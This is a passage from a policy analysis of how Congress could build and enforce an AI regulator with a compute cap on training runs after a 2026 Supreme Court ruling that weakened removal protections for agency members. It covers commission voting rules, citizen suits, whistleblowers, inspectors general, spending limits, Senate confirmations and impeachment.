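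In March 2025 Trump dismissed the FTC's two Democrats, Rebecca Slaughter and Alvaro Bedoya, because keeping them was inconsistent with his administration's priorities. Slaughter sued and won in the lower courts. On 29 June 2026, in *Trump v. Slaughter*, the Supreme Court ruled against her by six votes to three and overruled *Humphrey's Executor*. Chief Justice Roberts wrote that the FTC exercises executive power when it makes binding rules, decides cases against companies and sues them in court. Because the Constitution gives that power to the president, he must be able to dismiss those who use it for him.

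Justice Sonia Sotomayor, dissenting, pointed to more than a century of independent agencies and complained that the majority had left the limits of its decision unclear. On the same day, in *Trump v. Cook*, the Court upheld job protection for governors of the Federal Reserve, the central bank. The majority relied on the bank's particular history, which an AI agency would not share.

An AI commission would almost certainly need the powers that Roberts listed. If it could refuse licences for runs above 10^26 operations and fine developers, the president could dismiss its members at will. A board that only investigated accidents and published its findings might still be independent, because the Court did not decide whether such work is executive power. But that board could not enforce the cap. The ruling changes much less for the Department of Artificial Intelligence in the Sanders and Casar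 bill, because presidents could already dismiss the heads of cabinet departments.

Congress can still control how a commission makes decisions. The Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* (2026) suggests requiring a minimum number of members to be present, or more than a simple majority to act. If an AI commission had five members, no more than three from one party, and needed four votes to grant a licence, the president's party could not grant one alone. If the president dismissed the other members, the commission could not grant any licences. But if it also needed four votes to sue a developer, the same dismissals would stop enforcement. A drafter should therefore require fewer votes to sue than to grant a licence.

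The Court usually strikes down unconstitutional job protection but leaves the agency's powers in place, much as it removed only the legislative veto in *Chadha*. Members of Congress who want a powerful AI regulator only if it is independent could therefore write into the statute that its powers end if its independence does. For the compute cap, the statute would also have to say that the ban on unlicensed runs continues. Otherwise the ban could end along with the regulator's powers, which could benefit a president.

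### Drafting for enforcement

Several clauses would make it harder for a hostile president to neglect the cap.

| Clause | What it fixes | What it cannot fix |
|---|---|---|
| A mandatory duty with a date | A judge can identify and order the missing step | The agency may do the work badly |
| A right for citizens and states to sue | Enforcement no longer depends on the attorney general alone | Plaintiffs still need a concrete injury |
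| A private claim for damages | Injured rivals have a financial reason to sue | Federal agencies stay immune unless Congress waives immunity |
| Regular reports to Congress | Members learn which runs the government licensed or ignored | A report does not stop a run |
| Audits by an inspector general | An investigator inside the agency can see its records | The inspector can recommend changes but not order them |
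| Whistleblower protection | Employees can reveal a hidden run | Protection often comes only after retaliation |

The TikTok statute gave enforcement to the attorney general alone. That allowed Trump, in his last TikTok order, to call any attempt by states or private parties to enforce the statute an encroachment on executive power.

States have sometimes succeeded where individuals could not. In *Massachusetts v. EPA* (2007), the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) had refused to regulate greenhouse gases from new cars. The Supreme Court held 5–4 that Massachusetts could challenge the refusal because rising seas threatened its coast and Congress had given it a right to sue. It then ruled that the agency had to base its decision on the statute, not on policy preferences. The agency did not formally find that the gases were dangerous until December 2009, a delay in which a frontier AI developer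 could finish several training runs.

Private individuals cannot always recover damages, even when a company has plainly broken the law. TransUnion, a credit-reporting company, wrongly marked 8,185 people as possible matches for names on a government list of terrorists and other serious criminals. In *TransUnion v. Ramirez* (2021), the Supreme Court allowed damages for inaccurate files only to the 1,853 people whose reports the company had sent to other businesses. A clause offering $1,000 to every American after an unlicensed run would therefore fail for nearly all of them.

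Congress could instead let a private person sue on the government's behalf and keep part of the penalty, as the False Claims Act does for fraud against the government. The Court held in 2000 that such a person has standing because the government suffered the injury. Such a law would help an AI engineer who discovered that an employer had broken the cap. But the Justice Department can take over these cases and ask a judge to dismiss them. Defendants also argue that private people may not exercise executive power, and the reasoning in *Slaughter* strengthens that argument.

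Inspectors general, who watch agencies from inside, are vulnerable too. In January 2025 Trump dismissed about 17 of them without giving Congress the 30 days' notice and detailed reasons that the law requires. That September a federal judge ruled that he had broken the law, but she did not reinstate them, because he could then give notice and dismiss them again. The State Department has sent notices of international agreements late, which suggests that a deadline alone will not make agencies report on time.

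Whistleblowers matter most for secret government training, because outsiders may not know there is anything to challenge. An employee who knew of an illegal classified training run could lawfully take the details to an inspector general or, through the proper procedure, to a congressional intelligence committee, but not to a newspaper.

### What Congress can do itself

Congress can use its own powers without having standing to sue. One of these, withholding money, works best for stopping something the government is doing. In 1973 Congress barred the government from paying for bombing in Cambodia after 15 August, and the bombing stopped that day. A spending rider could likewise block a federal AI training run, but cutting funds will not make an unwilling attorney general prosecute a company.

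Committees can subpoena officials to explain why they are not enforcing the cap. In April 2019 the House Judiciary Committee subpoenaed Don McGahn, Trump's former White House counsel, and the administration told him not to appear. The committee sued, and an appeals court ruled that it had standing, but McGahn did not testify until June 2021, after Trump had left office. Each house can in principle arrest a witness who defies it, though neither has done so since the 1930s.

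The Senate's power over appointments is more useful to the incoming Democratic majority, because a simple majority can confirm or reject a nominee and the minority cannot filibuster. With 56 seats, Democrats could refuse to confirm an attorney general who would not promise to enforce the cap. In 1973 senators made Elliot Richardson promise to appoint an independent Watergate prosecutor before they confirmed him as attorney general. Richardson appointed one and resigned that October when Nixon told him to fire the prosecutor, but Nixon found another official to do it. A president can also often fill a vacancy for months with an acting official whom the Senate has not confirmed for that job.

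Congress can remove a president only through impeachment. The House can impeach by a simple majority, but conviction takes two-thirds of the senators present. The House has impeached three presidents, including Trump twice, and the Senate has acquitted them every time. Andrew Johnson was acquitted by one vote in 1868 after dismissing his secretary of war in defiance of a statute. Under *Slaughter*, he would now have a constitutional right to do so. Nixon resigned in 1974 because he expected to be removed.

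In February 2024 the House voted 214 to 213 to impeach Alejandro Mayorkas, Biden's homeland security secretary, on charges of failing to enforce the law. The charges were based partly on the immigration policy that Texas had challenged without success. The Senate dismissed them that April without a full trial. If every senator voted, Democrats would need 11 Republicans to convict a president who ignored the compute cap, the same number they would have needed to pass the cap over a veto.
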